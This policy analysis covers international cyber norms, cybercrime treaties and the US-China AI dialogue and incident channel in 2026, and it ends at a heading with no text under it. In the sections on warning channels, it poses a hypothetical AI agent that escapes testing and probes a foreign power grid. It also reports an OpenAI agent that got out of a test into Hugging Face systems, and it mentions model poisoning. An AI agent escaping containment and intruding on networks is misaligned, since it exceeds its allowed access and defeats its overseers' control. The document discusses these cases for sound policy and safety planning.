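The first plenary, from 20 to 24 July 2026, settled little beyond procedure. In March, members had failed to agree on an agenda. The United States had reserved its position, preferring to let the July meeting adopt its own agenda, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. López then drafted a compromise agenda for 2026 and 2027, which delegations adopted without objection on the first morning of the plenary.

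Choosing leaders for the thematic groups caused more trouble. In March Russia, supported by China, Iran and others, had argued that members must approve them by consensus. After consultations, López herself named Australia and Egypt to lead the first group and Malaysia and the Netherlands to lead the second. Most delegations welcomed the choice, but Nicaragua and Venezuela were among those who still objected to the method, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The first group will concentrate on emerging threats to critical infrastructure, including those from new technology.

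AI came up throughout the debate on threats. States including France, Japan and Brazil described it as a force multiplier that automates the search for vulnerabilities and lets attackers with few resources do more. Some delegations warned against repeating the work of other UN bodies on AI. López co-chairs one of these, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, so she is well placed to connect its work with the plenary's. But the plenary took no decision on how the norms apply to AI.

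The most bitter unresolved dispute is over which outside organisations may attend. Of the 92 companies, research institutes and other organisations that applied, 50 were excluded because at least one state objected, and states need not give a reason for objecting. In the United Nations' transcript *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), López tells delegates that she had consulted the eight objecting states and that all had held to their objections. The exclusions matter because private companies run most of the networks under discussion and often detect intrusions before governments do. Members also disagree on whether the same veto applies to the thematic groups.

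States also still disagree over new norms and a binding treaty. López is still consulting on how the groups' recommendations will reach the 2027 plenary. According to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), by the Russian information security association NAIIS, Russia used the meeting to press for binding agreements and to propose UN-run cyber exercises for developing countries.

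At the closing meeting, according to the United Nations transcript, Russia's delegate complained of "outrageous anti-Russian attacks" by Italy, which had brought up attacks on Ukraine's civilian infrastructure. Ukraine replied that governments name those responsible so that they can protest together against malicious behaviour. The exchange ended there because the Mechanism has no procedure for examining an accusation.

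The thematic groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026. López asked delegations in July not to turn her plan for them into "an endless negotiation over every word".

### The points of contact directory

The directory is the most practical thing the UN process has produced. Each participating government names diplomatic and technical contacts. The 2015 experts had proposed such a list, but states did not agree to create it until 2022. *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026) shows that the United States and China were both among the early doubters. States worried about cost, sovereignty and overlap with regional lists.

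The directory opened on 9 May 2024 with contacts from 92 states. By October 2025 more than 120 states had joined, according to Digital Watch's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025). That leaves roughly 70 UN members outside it.

The UN Secretariat has sent test messages ("pings") twice a year since June 2024, and asks for confirmation within 24 hours. The tests show that someone reads the messages, but not that this person has the authority to act on them. The UN therefore also ran a four-day simulation in March 2025, in which officials practised the diplomatic and technical roles. The working group asked for such exercises to be held regularly.

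States have kept the directory's purpose narrow. Some objected to proposals for real-time information sharing and a way to settle disputes, and others did not want anyone to use the directory to pass political judgement on another state's actions. Members have not agreed on a standard form for messages. The Secretariat drafted one, but governments agreed only to keep discussing it, partly because a form could slow people down in an emergency.

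The directory is most useful to governments that have no other way to contact each other, as the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, noted at the July plenary. Most US cyber channels to Beijing and Moscow are at best dormant, so a UN contact could also serve as a fallback for an American official who did not know whom to call, though no such use is publicly known.

The other seven global measures consist mainly of dialogue, training and the exchange of national strategies and good practice. A few states suggested that governments should also be open about their own cyber capabilities, but the idea got no support. Iran has pressed for a ninth measure to guarantee all states access to the market for secure technology. The United States and others resisted linking confidence-building to market access.

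### The G20 pledge

The G20's pledge of November 2015 covers commercial cyber espionage, which the UN norms do not. Meeting in Antalya, Turkey, leaders of the largest economies affirmed that no country should "conduct or support" the theft of trade secrets through ICTs to give companies an advantage. The pledge omits the word "knowingly", as do the British and Australian agreements with China. The leaders also affirmed that international law applies to states' use of ICTs.

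The G20 pledge remains the main text in which the United States, China and Russia all accept a rule against commercial cyber espionage. But the G20 created nothing to support it, such as regular reviews, contacts for complaints or an agreed way to tell commercial theft from ordinary spying. The pledge is dormant, in that no member has withdrawn it but none is known to be using it.

### The European confidence-building measures

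The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 members, including the United States, Russia and Ukraine, but not China. They agreed on eleven voluntary measures for cyberspace in 2013 and added five in 2016. Under these measures, governments name contacts, exchange information on their strategies and terminology, and encourage people to report vulnerabilities responsibly. A state worried about an incident can also ask another for consultations, to keep a misunderstanding from growing into a political or military crisis.

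These measures were the model for much of what followed. Dominioni counted 81 references to the OSCE in states' statements on confidence-building at the UN working group, more than to any other regional body except the EU.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 badly damaged the OSCE, which also works by consensus. Its members have been unable to agree on a regular annual budget since. The sixteen measures remain in force, and officials continued to test the contact network after 2022, but it is doubtful that Russia and a Western government would use the measures in a serious incident. The consultation procedure was designed for such incidents, yet no government is publicly known to have used it over the war.

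The ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue centred on South-East Asia with its own cyber confidence-building measures, is the nearest regional equivalent that includes China as well as the United States and Russia.

### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement covers the trade in hacking tools rather than their use. Its 42 members, which include the United States and Russia but not China, keep common lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses. The arrangement is not legally binding, and each member decides under its own law whether to license an export.

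In December 2013 the members added controls related to "intrusion software", meaning code that evades a computer's defences to extract or change data or to make a program run an outsider's instructions. The controls apply to the systems used to create, deliver or command this code and to the technology for developing it, but not to the code itself. The members mainly wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments.

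Security researchers protested that the wording would also cover their everyday work, because people who repair flaws exchange the same technical details as people who exploit them. The United States withdrew its first attempt at a national rule after heavy criticism in 2015. Two years later the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response. The American controls took effect in 2022.

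The controls remain in force, but they have two large gaps. China does not take part in them, although it has its own export controls. The lists also exempt software already in the public domain, so they are a poor fit for anything a developer publishes for all to download, including open-weight models. Changing the lists requires consensus, and Russia has obstructed many updates since 2022. The United States and its allies have increasingly responded by coordinating new controls among themselves.

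### Two conventions on cybercrime

The two treaties in this field are the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention and the UN Convention against Cybercrime, often called the Hanoi Convention after the city where it opened for signature in October 2025. Both require states to make certain acts crimes in their own law, empower their police to preserve and seize electronic evidence, and help other parties with their investigations. Each also provides for a network of contacts available at all hours.

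The Budapest Convention has been in force since 2004 and has around 80 parties, many of them outside Europe. The United States joined in 2006. Russia never joined, even while it belonged to the Council of Europe. It objects mainly to a provision that lets investigators in one member state obtain data stored in another without asking that state, if someone with lawful authority over the data consents. China has also stayed out and has preferred a treaty negotiated at the UN.

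Russia began the campaign for a UN cybercrime treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to start negotiations, with the United States and the EU opposed. Western governments got much of what they wanted in the talks, including a shorter list of crimes than Russia had proposed. The Assembly adopted the text without a vote in December 2024. China, Russia, Britain and the EU were among about seventy signatories in Hanoi, but the United States did not sign.

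Both treaties cover illegal access, interception, interference with data and systems, fraud, and images of child sexual abuse. The Budapest Convention adds copyright offences. The Hanoi Convention adds the grooming of children, the sharing of intimate images without consent, and the laundering of criminal proceeds.

The sharpest dispute over the Hanoi Convention is about electronic evidence. Parties must help each other collect it for any "serious crime", defined as one that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, whether or not the offender used a computer. Human rights groups fear that a government that imprisons its critics could demand their data from abroad. The Budapest Convention also allows cooperation on evidence of offline crimes, but a worldwide treaty brings in far more governments that treat dissent as a crime.

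The Hanoi text does contain safeguards. Under one clause, nothing in the treaty permits the suppression of human rights, including freedom of expression. During the negotiations Iran forced a vote on deleting that clause and lost by a wide margin. A state may also refuse a request if it has substantial grounds to believe that the purpose is to punish someone for reasons such as political opinions or religion. Police powers must respect proportionality and international human rights law, but the details, such as review by a judge, depend largely on each country's own law. The Budapest Convention also leaves much to national law, though it refers more directly to human rights treaties, and most of its European parties answer to a regional human rights court. Critics of the Hanoi text also wanted explicit protection for security researchers but did not get it.

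As of December 2026, the Hanoi Convention is very probably not yet in force. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, and the exact number of ratifications so far is unclear. But it has been open for signature for little more than a year, and the UN's earlier conventions on organised crime and corruption each took at least two years to enter into force.

Even when it is, it may do little about the hardest cases between rivals. Both conventions let a state refuse to extradite its own citizens as long as it considers prosecuting them itself, and Russia's constitution forbids such extradition. Neither treaty restricts hacking by governments, because the offences cover only acts committed "without right", and an intelligence officer normally has his own state's permission.

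### Multilateral agreements in December 2026

| Instrument | Legal force | Rival powers taking part | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven UN norms (2015) | Voluntary | United States, China, Russia | In force; reaffirmed July 2025 |
| Global Mechanism (2026) | Permanent UN forum; decides by consensus | United States, China, Russia | In force; thematic groups first meet 7–11 December 2026 |
| Points of contact directory (2024) | Voluntary confidence-building measure | All three agreed to create it | In force; more than 120 states by October 2025 |
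| G20 pledge on commercial cyber espionage (2015) | Political commitment | United States, China, Russia | Dormant |
| OSCE confidence-building measures (2013, 2016) | Voluntary | United States, Russia | In force, but weakened since 2022 |
| Wassenaar controls on intrusion software (2013) | Political commitment, carried out through national law | United States, Russia | In force; Russia obstructs many updates |
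| Budapest Convention (2001) | Treaty | United States | In force since 2004; around 80 parties |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime (Hanoi, 2025) | Treaty, binding once in force on states that ratify | China and Russia have signed; United States did not sign in Hanoi | Very probably not yet in force; needs 40 ratifications |

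## The case for extending existing cyber norms to AI

Supporters of this view argue that governments already have rules for AI-driven hacking. The eleven UN norms, and the international law behind them, apply to a state's actions and the harm they cause, whatever tool it uses. A state that shuts down another's hospitals has done the same thing whether an officer typed each command or an AI agent worked out the steps. In their view, governments only need to spell out what the rules require when AI is involved.

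### Rules about conduct rather than tools

Lawyers have long read the law on force as covering new technology. In 1996 the International Court of Justice, advising the UN on nuclear weapons, found that the Charter's rules on force apply "regardless of the weapons employed". In 2013 UN experts, including Americans, Chinese and Russians, agreed that the Charter also covers states' use of computers, which its drafters almost certainly did not have in mind in 1945.

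The norms can be read the same way. In the Global Mechanism's debate on norms on 21 July 2026, Brazil credited their drafters with "focusing on actions rather than on specific technologies", according to the United Nations transcript. The EU gave ransomware as an example. The norms never mention it, but under them, states should not disrupt critical infrastructure, and that includes using ransomware to do so.

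Switzerland applied this reasoning to AI. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism on Information and Communications* (2026), a meeting transcript, records the Swiss delegate as seeing no need for new voluntary norms or confidence-building measures for AI. In the delegate's view, those that states have already agreed "were not created for any particular technology", so they can usually cover AI as they stand.

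Another argument for extending existing norms is that a norm about a particular kind of AI has to define it, and definitions in this field go out of date quickly. If governments had written a norm in early 2026 for the most capable closed models, open-weight models would have matched them within months without being covered.

Negotiating new norms also gives every government a chance to add its own demands. In a speech in July, China asked for a norm on AI along with norms on data security, critical infrastructure and supply chains. The supply chain norm would oppose politically motivated "fragmentation", presumably a reference to American export controls. Washington would be unlikely to accept that in exchange for a norm on AI. All three powers have already accepted the eleven existing norms.

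But showing that a rule applies to AI does not settle what the rule requires. By October 2026, only 37 states had published positions on how international law applies in cyberspace, according to *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026). That is fewer than one in five UN members. The African Union and the EU have also issued common positions, but most governments have not explained in detail how they interpret the law on ordinary hacking, let alone hacking by AI.

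### What states said about AI in July 2026

Delegations broadly agreed that AI makes attackers more effective. Singapore divided the effect into speed, scale and accessibility: AI shortens the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it, allows thousands of cheap attacks at once, and helps people with little skill carry out attacks. Algeria feared that if only a few countries had advanced AI, the digital divide would become "a security divide".

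States disagreed about whether AI calls for new norms. China was the clearest advocate of new norms, and its delegate wanted, in the interpreter's English, to "establish a barrier for the frontier AI models", which probably meant safeguards rather than a ban. Morocco said that the list of norms should not be "set in stone" now that AI has arrived, and asked the thematic groups to propose additions in due course. Thailand was open to new norms on emerging threats as long as they did not shut poorer countries out of technology.

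Botswana, by contrast, called the eleven norms sufficient, and South Korea wanted to put existing commitments into practice before developing others. Vanuatu said "the task before us is observance, not expansion". Colombia held a similar position but left room for further principles on emerging technologies. Brazil, which had praised the original drafting, saw no conflict between carrying out the old norms and agreeing on new ones, as long as all states could take part in writing them.

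Cuba argued that voluntary norms depend on political will and that the rising number of attacks shows they are not enough. It also said the norms lack universal acceptance because the experts who wrote them came from only some member states. Even so, Cuba did not block the 2025 report that reaffirmed them.

Several states wanted the forum to take up AI without necessarily adding norms. South Africa and Italy proposed it as a subject for the December meetings, and the African Union's representative asked for it to be a priority. Türkiye suggested that advanced AI models might become a standing item in the debate on threats. It offered five ideas:

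- shared assessments of the risks from AI-enabled threats
- voluntary norms and safeguards for developing and deploying highly capable models
- consideration of who should have access to the most sensitive capabilities
- organised sharing of information about AI-enabled incidents
- closer links with international work on AI governance

Türkiye added that the Mechanism should avoid duplicating other UN talks. Switzerland made the same point and named the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first session had ended in Geneva less than two weeks earlier. Estonia said the Mechanism is not a forum for negotiating rules on AI governance, but that it should deal with AI's effects on cyber threats.

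Estonia's boundary is sensible, but it divides the items on Türkiye's list. Sharing information about AI-enabled attacks falls on the cyber side, while safeguards for developing a model look more like AI governance, even when they are meant to prevent hacking. Estonia's approach therefore favours guidance for governments that use AI, or suffer attacks by it, over rules for the companies that build it.

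### The thematic group on emerging threats

Any guidance on AI would probably start in the thematic group on emerging threats, at its meeting of 7 to 11 December. According to UNIDIR, the group's subject includes the "impacts of technological developments affecting critical infrastructure". To prepare, López proposed topics at the end of August, began assembling a pool of experts in September and sent out guiding questions in mid-November.

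The remit covers AI when it affects power, water, hospitals and similar services. This includes an AI agent that disables a water plant, and arguably an attack on the AI software that helps run one. It is a poor fit for AI-assisted theft of trade secrets, which the eleven norms do not cover either.

AI will also compete with other topics for the group's time. Germany, Ireland and others wanted the group to discuss attacks on health care, and South Korea proposed ransomware. South Africa asked it to discuss the three norms on critical infrastructure. New Zealand warned that trying to do too much at once "risks doing nothing at all". China objected to letting the chair choose topics based on how much support they had, which it said would "turn consensus into a certain kind of voting".

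The group will not settle in one week how the norms apply to AI. EU Cyber Direct thinks shared understandings of how existing norms apply to concrete threats are among the Mechanism's more plausible early results. Supporters of extending the norms need similar understandings for AI. But the group may struggle to hear from the people who know most about AI attacks, because delegations disagree on whether its informal status allows it to invite experts whom the plenary has excluded.

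### What AI guidance could contain

In July, governments more often named AI problems that the norms should cover than proposed wording to address them. AI agents are the hardest of these problems to fit into the norms. EU Cyber Direct observes that AI introduces kinds of autonomy that strain norms "written for human-directed conduct". Switzerland mentioned autonomous operations but proposed no text on them.

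Guidance could make a government responsible for whatever its AI agents do, including things nobody ordered. There is a precedent in the law of state responsibility, under which a state is responsible for what its officials do in their official role even when they disobey instructions. Guidance could also set an expectation that a government will stop an agent operating from its territory once another state has sent it the details, even if nobody ordered the attack.

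Protecting AI data centres would take less negotiation. Each government decides which of its systems are critical, so it can add data centres to its list and announce this without other states' agreement. Vanuatu tried something similar in July, when it invited other states to affirm that the norms protect the networks it uses for disaster warnings. Mexico gave a reason to treat AI the same way when it pointed out that other critical infrastructure is coming to depend on AI.

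However, the wording of the norms fits some data centres better than others. The main norm on critical infrastructure concerns services to the public, so it easily covers a data centre whose models help run hospitals. It may not cover one that only trains a company's next model, although a rival afraid of falling behind in AI would have more reason to attack that one.

Guidance on AI models would have to distinguish tampering with a model from copying it. Estonia warned of attacks that manipulate AI systems or "poison" them, for instance by corrupting their training data. If a poisoned model disrupts a city's water supply, the norm on critical infrastructure arguably covers the attack. Under the supply-chain norm, states should also try to prevent harmful hidden functions, which could include a flaw planted in a model before delivery. But no norm bars spies from copying a model's parameters,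 and the three powers are unlikely to accept guidance that turns a norm against sabotage into one against espionage.

The norm on reporting vulnerabilities needs updating for a different reason. It was meant to increase reporting, but AI now finds flaws faster than many developers can repair them. Switzerland warned that current models overwhelm software providers, especially the maintainers of open-source software. Guidance could encourage people who use AI to find flaws to check each flaw before reporting it, include a proposed repair, and withhold the details until users have had time to install the repair. Italy asked for coordinated disclosure procedures and legal protection for researchers who act in good faith.

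All three powers would gain from such guidance, since they depend on much of the same open-source software. But their intelligence agencies also benefit from unpatched flaws. The United States has a formal process for deciding which flaws to disclose and which to keep for its own operations. Since 2021 China has required suppliers to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours. A norm that merely encourages reporting restricts neither practice, and guidance under it would probably have to do the same.

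### Carrying the norms over to military AI

A more ambitious proposal would extend the norms beyond hacking. In September 2026, UNIDIR published a study on adapting them to military AI. *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026) examines what future talks on military AI could learn from the UN's work on cyber security, including areas of convergence, cooperation, accountability and confidence-building.

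This goes further than the Swiss position. Switzerland was talking about hacking, which the norms already cover, while an AI system that selects artillery targets may involve no hacking. States also discuss military AI in separate meetings. They held their first informal UN exchanges on it in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, according to GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). The paper says a permanent forum is possible but notes that the great powers are reluctant to make norms together.

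Some of the eleven norms could be applied to AI. The norm on weighing all the facts after an incident would need little change, since it is good advice whether the incident is a power cut or a military drone straying across a border. The supply-chain norm would also suit armed forces that buy AI models from contractors.

The norm on vulnerabilities would need rewriting. When someone reports a flaw in civilian software, the maker can repair it for everyone, but an army that disclosed a flaw in its targeting system would be helping its enemy. The Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* points out that AI-enabled military systems have new weaknesses that opponents may exploit through cyber operations. The norm on territory also fits AI poorly. It assumes that a government can act against harmful activity within its borders, but a foreign army can download an open-weight model and run it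 on its own machines.

Other norms have no obvious counterpart in military AI. For example, one protects computer emergency response teams, which have no widely recognised equivalent there. Nor do any of the eleven norms cover how much control a person must keep over a decision to use force, which has dominated talks on autonomous weapons for years. States could therefore apply some habits from cyber diplomacy to military AI, such as checking the facts before retaliating, but not a ready-made set of rules.

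### Vague norms and written guidance

The main objection to extending existing cyber norms to AI is that they were already vague, and extending them makes them vaguer. If an AI agent damaged a foreign data centre, the accused government could deny both that the data centre was critical infrastructure and that anyone intended the damage. Both defences were available before AI, but AI makes each more believable. UNIDIR's *The evolving road from dial ups to qubits* gives the objection some support, noting that governance of the link between AI and cyber security "does not clearly fit into" the UN's existing framework for state conduct in cyberspace.

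Supporters reply that written guidance can narrow a norm without renegotiating it. They point to 2021, when experts from 25 states, again including all three powers, agreed on explanatory text for each of the eleven norms. The experts wrote, for example, that a state should take reasonable steps to end harmful activity on its territory once it knows of it, but that nobody expects it to monitor everything on its networks. This is much clearer than the norm alone, and a similar paragraph on AI agents seems achievable.

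Governments have begun to use the 2021 text. Before the July plenary, the EU published an account of how it carries out the norms, following the guidance norm by norm. The Netherlands called this a model for voluntary reporting by all states. South Korea and others want to finish the checklist of practical steps that the previous working group left unadopted, and lines on AI could be added to it. This work matters because agreement alone is not enough. *A UN Effect* (Pawlak, 2026) argues that the norms' effect on international security depends on what governments do with them.

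But the EU's account mostly describes laws, agencies and networks that help Europe protect itself and respond to attacks. Guidance works well for such duties because governments have little to hide about them. It has done less for norms of restraint. For example, the 2021 text lists sectors that a state might treat as critical, but leaves open whether planting code in a rival's power grid for later use breaks the norm. Rivals would most want clarity on this point, though they also have an interest in avoiding it.

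The need for consensus makes a clear answer even less likely. *UN Norms* (Wired-Gov, 2026), a reposted commentary, says the working group's final report in 2025 "broke little new ground". UN guidance on AI will therefore probably come slowly and deal mostly with defence. Governments that want more can publish their own interpretations of particular norms, as Colombia urged in July. For example, the United States or China could declare that it will treat any attack by an AI agent it has deployed as its own act. The other country would not be bound by the declaration but could hold the declaring country to it.

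## The case for narrow warning channels and work on shared dangers

UN guidance on AI will probably take years, and an AI agent could stray into a foreign power grid long before then. Supporters of narrower cooperation want rivals to start by warning each other of accidents and acting together against criminals and terrorists who threaten both. They think this requires neither trust nor shared values, because each government already has an interest in doing it.

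Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that escapes and starts probing the network of a Chinese electricity company. The defenders see an intrusion from American servers that looks like preparation for sabotage. Washington would want Beijing to know that nobody had ordered the intrusion, and Beijing would want to know too, because retaliating by mistake could start an unwanted conflict.

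Something like this has reportedly happened already, though not between governments. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that got out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it. Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that governments that distrust each other may have little time or information to tell such a failure from an attack.

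A government could falsely describe a deliberate operation as an accident. But the other side can compare the details of the warning with its own logs, and it keeps every option it had before the call.

### From Geneva to Beijing, May 2024 to May 2026

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says the meeting focused on military uses. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader agenda that included AI's risks and its global governance.

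The two delegations were badly matched. The United States sent technical experts, led by White House and State Department officials, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the discussion drifted into politics and trade. A veteran American diplomat, writing in ChinaTalk's *how trump and xi can do ai safety*, says past efforts turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or were derailed by unrelated disputes. Less than a month after Geneva, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl 2024) proposed something close to what the two governments agreed on two years later.

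In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither leader made his position conditional on the other's. Each supported human control for his own reasons, and they negotiated only over when and how to say so. MacCarthy and Schonander see this as a model for later understandings on AI.

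The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It leaves both countries free to use AI elsewhere in their nuclear forces, for example to analyse warning data, and it does not mention hacking. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He proposes that the two sides go through each step of a nuclear decision and agree where AI is too dangerous. He also wants Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle of human control. Britain and France made a similar commitment alongside the United States in 2022, but Russia has not, so its agreement matters most.

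After Donald Trump returned to office, he and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in 2025, and both sides said they would pursue cooperation on AI. But officials held no further dialogue on AI for more than two years after the Geneva talks.

MacCarthy and Schonander say the idea was revived by Claude Mythos, a model from the American AI company Anthropic. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release it to the public. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could strengthen their systems. That group has since grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, but none of the original members was Chinese, and Anthropic turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access.

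Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that May to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue on 19 May. Xiao notes that Beijing had still not published a clear agenda by September, which left Washington to shape much of it.

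Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment wrote in May that "there will never be a good time for U.S.-China AI diplomacy," but he thought 2026 was much more promising than 2024.

### What the two governments agreed in Washington

The first exchange under Trump took place in September 2026, shortly before Xi's state visit. It was part of the eighth round of US-China trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

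This arrangement has a practical advantage, because the trade teams meet often and have their leaders' attention. But trade officials do not normally test AI models or respond to intrusions. A quarrel over tariffs could also interrupt the AI talks, and export controls on AI chips are hard to keep out of a trade negotiation. MacCarthy and Schonander had wanted to keep those controls off the agenda.

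At the end of the visit, the White House and China's cabinet, the State Council, each published an account of what the leaders had agreed. The American account is *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
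|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Stage reached | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | Exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

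The American and Chinese texts are so similar that officials probably drafted them together. The obvious difference is the name of the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence". The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use his term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text does not use it.

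The White House uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, so neither government can mean it in the sense researchers normally do, which is a system that far surpasses people at almost everything. Under the researchers' definition, the American text might not cover an accident with an ordinary AI agent. Still, if one side later complains that it should have received a warning, the two governments will have no common definition to argue from.

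Both passages describe a political commitment to talk and to set up a channel, but they give no date for the channel to open and don't limit what either country may build or do. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

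### Shenzhen and the missing November round

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The most striking result is public only through Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a republished Reuters report, quotes him at length.

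Bessent described the agreement in more than one way. His phrase "any military decisions" would cover a drone choosing where to fly. But he later said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. Under the narrower wording, an AI agent could disable a radar station on its own as long as nobody considered that a major operation. "Involved" is also vague, since a commander who approves a plan in the morning is involved in what an agent does that night. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the promise would work.

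The Chinese account does not confirm it. Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), the state news agency's report of the meeting, says Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI risks and "ensure that AI is always under human control". It does not mention military decisions. Xi had used almost the same phrase at a conference in Shanghai in July, so it is hard to read as a new concession to Washington. The Shenzhen agreement therefore rests on weaker evidence than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which both governments affirmed.

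The next round of the AI dialogue was due the same month. On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred him to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应*. On 24 November, a caption to Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the round as scheduled for that month.

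Neither government is known to have announced that the round took place. It was more likely delayed, because China had announced the September exchange within days. But officials may have met privately, or the White House may count the leaders' conversation as the round, since Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

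### What is public about the incident channel

As of early December 2026, the AI incident channel has been promised, but neither government is known to have opened it. Bessent has said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The two governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

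Staffing matters because the people who understand an AI accident can rarely speak for a government, a problem Xiao calls the "expertise-authority gap". A company would probably be the first to notice that its agent had escaped. It would then have to tell an official who could understand the problem, get permission to warn a rival state and reach someone on duty there at any hour. None of this will work if the company hesitates to report the escape. A permanent office would also be safer than a single official, since the White House later abolished the post responsible for its end of the 2013 voice line to Moscow.

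The two sides also need to decide which incidents are serious enough to report. If the threshold is too low, the channel will fill with trivial reports, perhaps of incidents like those in AISI's July tests, which caused no known harm. If it is too high, officials will spend the first hours debating whether to call. A workable rule might require a warning whenever an agent has entered a network in the other country without permission, or whenever its operator cannot stop it and does not know where it has gone.

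An agreement would also need to cover what each side must do after a warning arrives. The receiving government could at least acknowledge the warning and say whether it has found the agent. The sender could promise updates and help with the clean-up. The two would have to settle whether the receiver may publish the warning or use it to justify sanctions, because a government that expects its warning to appear in an indictment will not send one.

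A channel only for warnings about one's own models would also miss a likely kind of incident. If a criminal alters an open-weight model and runs it from a third country, the developer may not know. The victim would have to make the call, to ask a question rather than give a warning. The channel should therefore carry inquiries as well as alerts, as the US-Russian arrangements of 2013 did.

It is also unclear how the channel fits with the memorandum on military crisis communication that the two countries agreed in September to sign. Wu reports that China's one-page statement gave few details. If a military AI agent went astray, officials on each side might assume that the incident was being handled through the other line.

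### Criminals and terrorists as a common enemy

Xiao considers misuse by non-state groups the most promising subject for early cooperation. Neither government wants a terrorist to use AI to make a pathogen or a gang to use it to black out a city, and both have said so in some form. Bessent named non-state actors as the reason for the protocol he described in May. In the White House talks on 24 September, Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the abuse of AI, according to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026).

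Xiao's proposal to cooperate against AI-enabled fraud would extend work that the police already do. In Shenzhen, Xi praised joint work against drugs and telecom fraud, and fraudsters now use AI to imitate voices and write convincing messages.

Bessent's stated aim of keeping powerful models out of the wrong hands is much harder to achieve. MacCarthy and Schonander observe that almost all Chinese models are open, as part of a strategy to spread them at home and abroad. They advise Washington not to use the talks to press China to restrict these models, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry, and because the United States also encourages open models. If the models stay open, the two governments cannot keep them from criminals, but they can still pursue the criminals by sharing evidence, shutting down servers and making arrests.

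The United States has also suggested that the two countries jointly monitor AI-directed cyberattacks, while laboratories police themselves. Neither idea appears in the September passages on AI. Joint monitoring would help spot campaigns that hit both countries at once. But each side would have to share some of what it sees on its own networks, which would reveal what it misses. It would be safer to exchange reports on particular criminal campaigns after each side had removed anything that exposed its methods.

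Self-policing by laboratories would have uneven results. A company that runs a model on its own servers can look for hackers among its customers and cut them off, but a developer that has published its model's parameters cannot. The burden would therefore fall mainly on American companies with closed models, and attackers could move to open ones.

Even joint action against criminals requires both governments to regard the same people as criminals. Some hackers steal for themselves and also work for a state. If American officials reported an AI-run break-in by such a group, Chinese police might find that the suspects had ties to an intelligence service, and the reverse could also happen. Cooperation is likely to go furthest against groups that neither state finds useful, such as fraud rings and terrorists.

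### How much to ask of the talks

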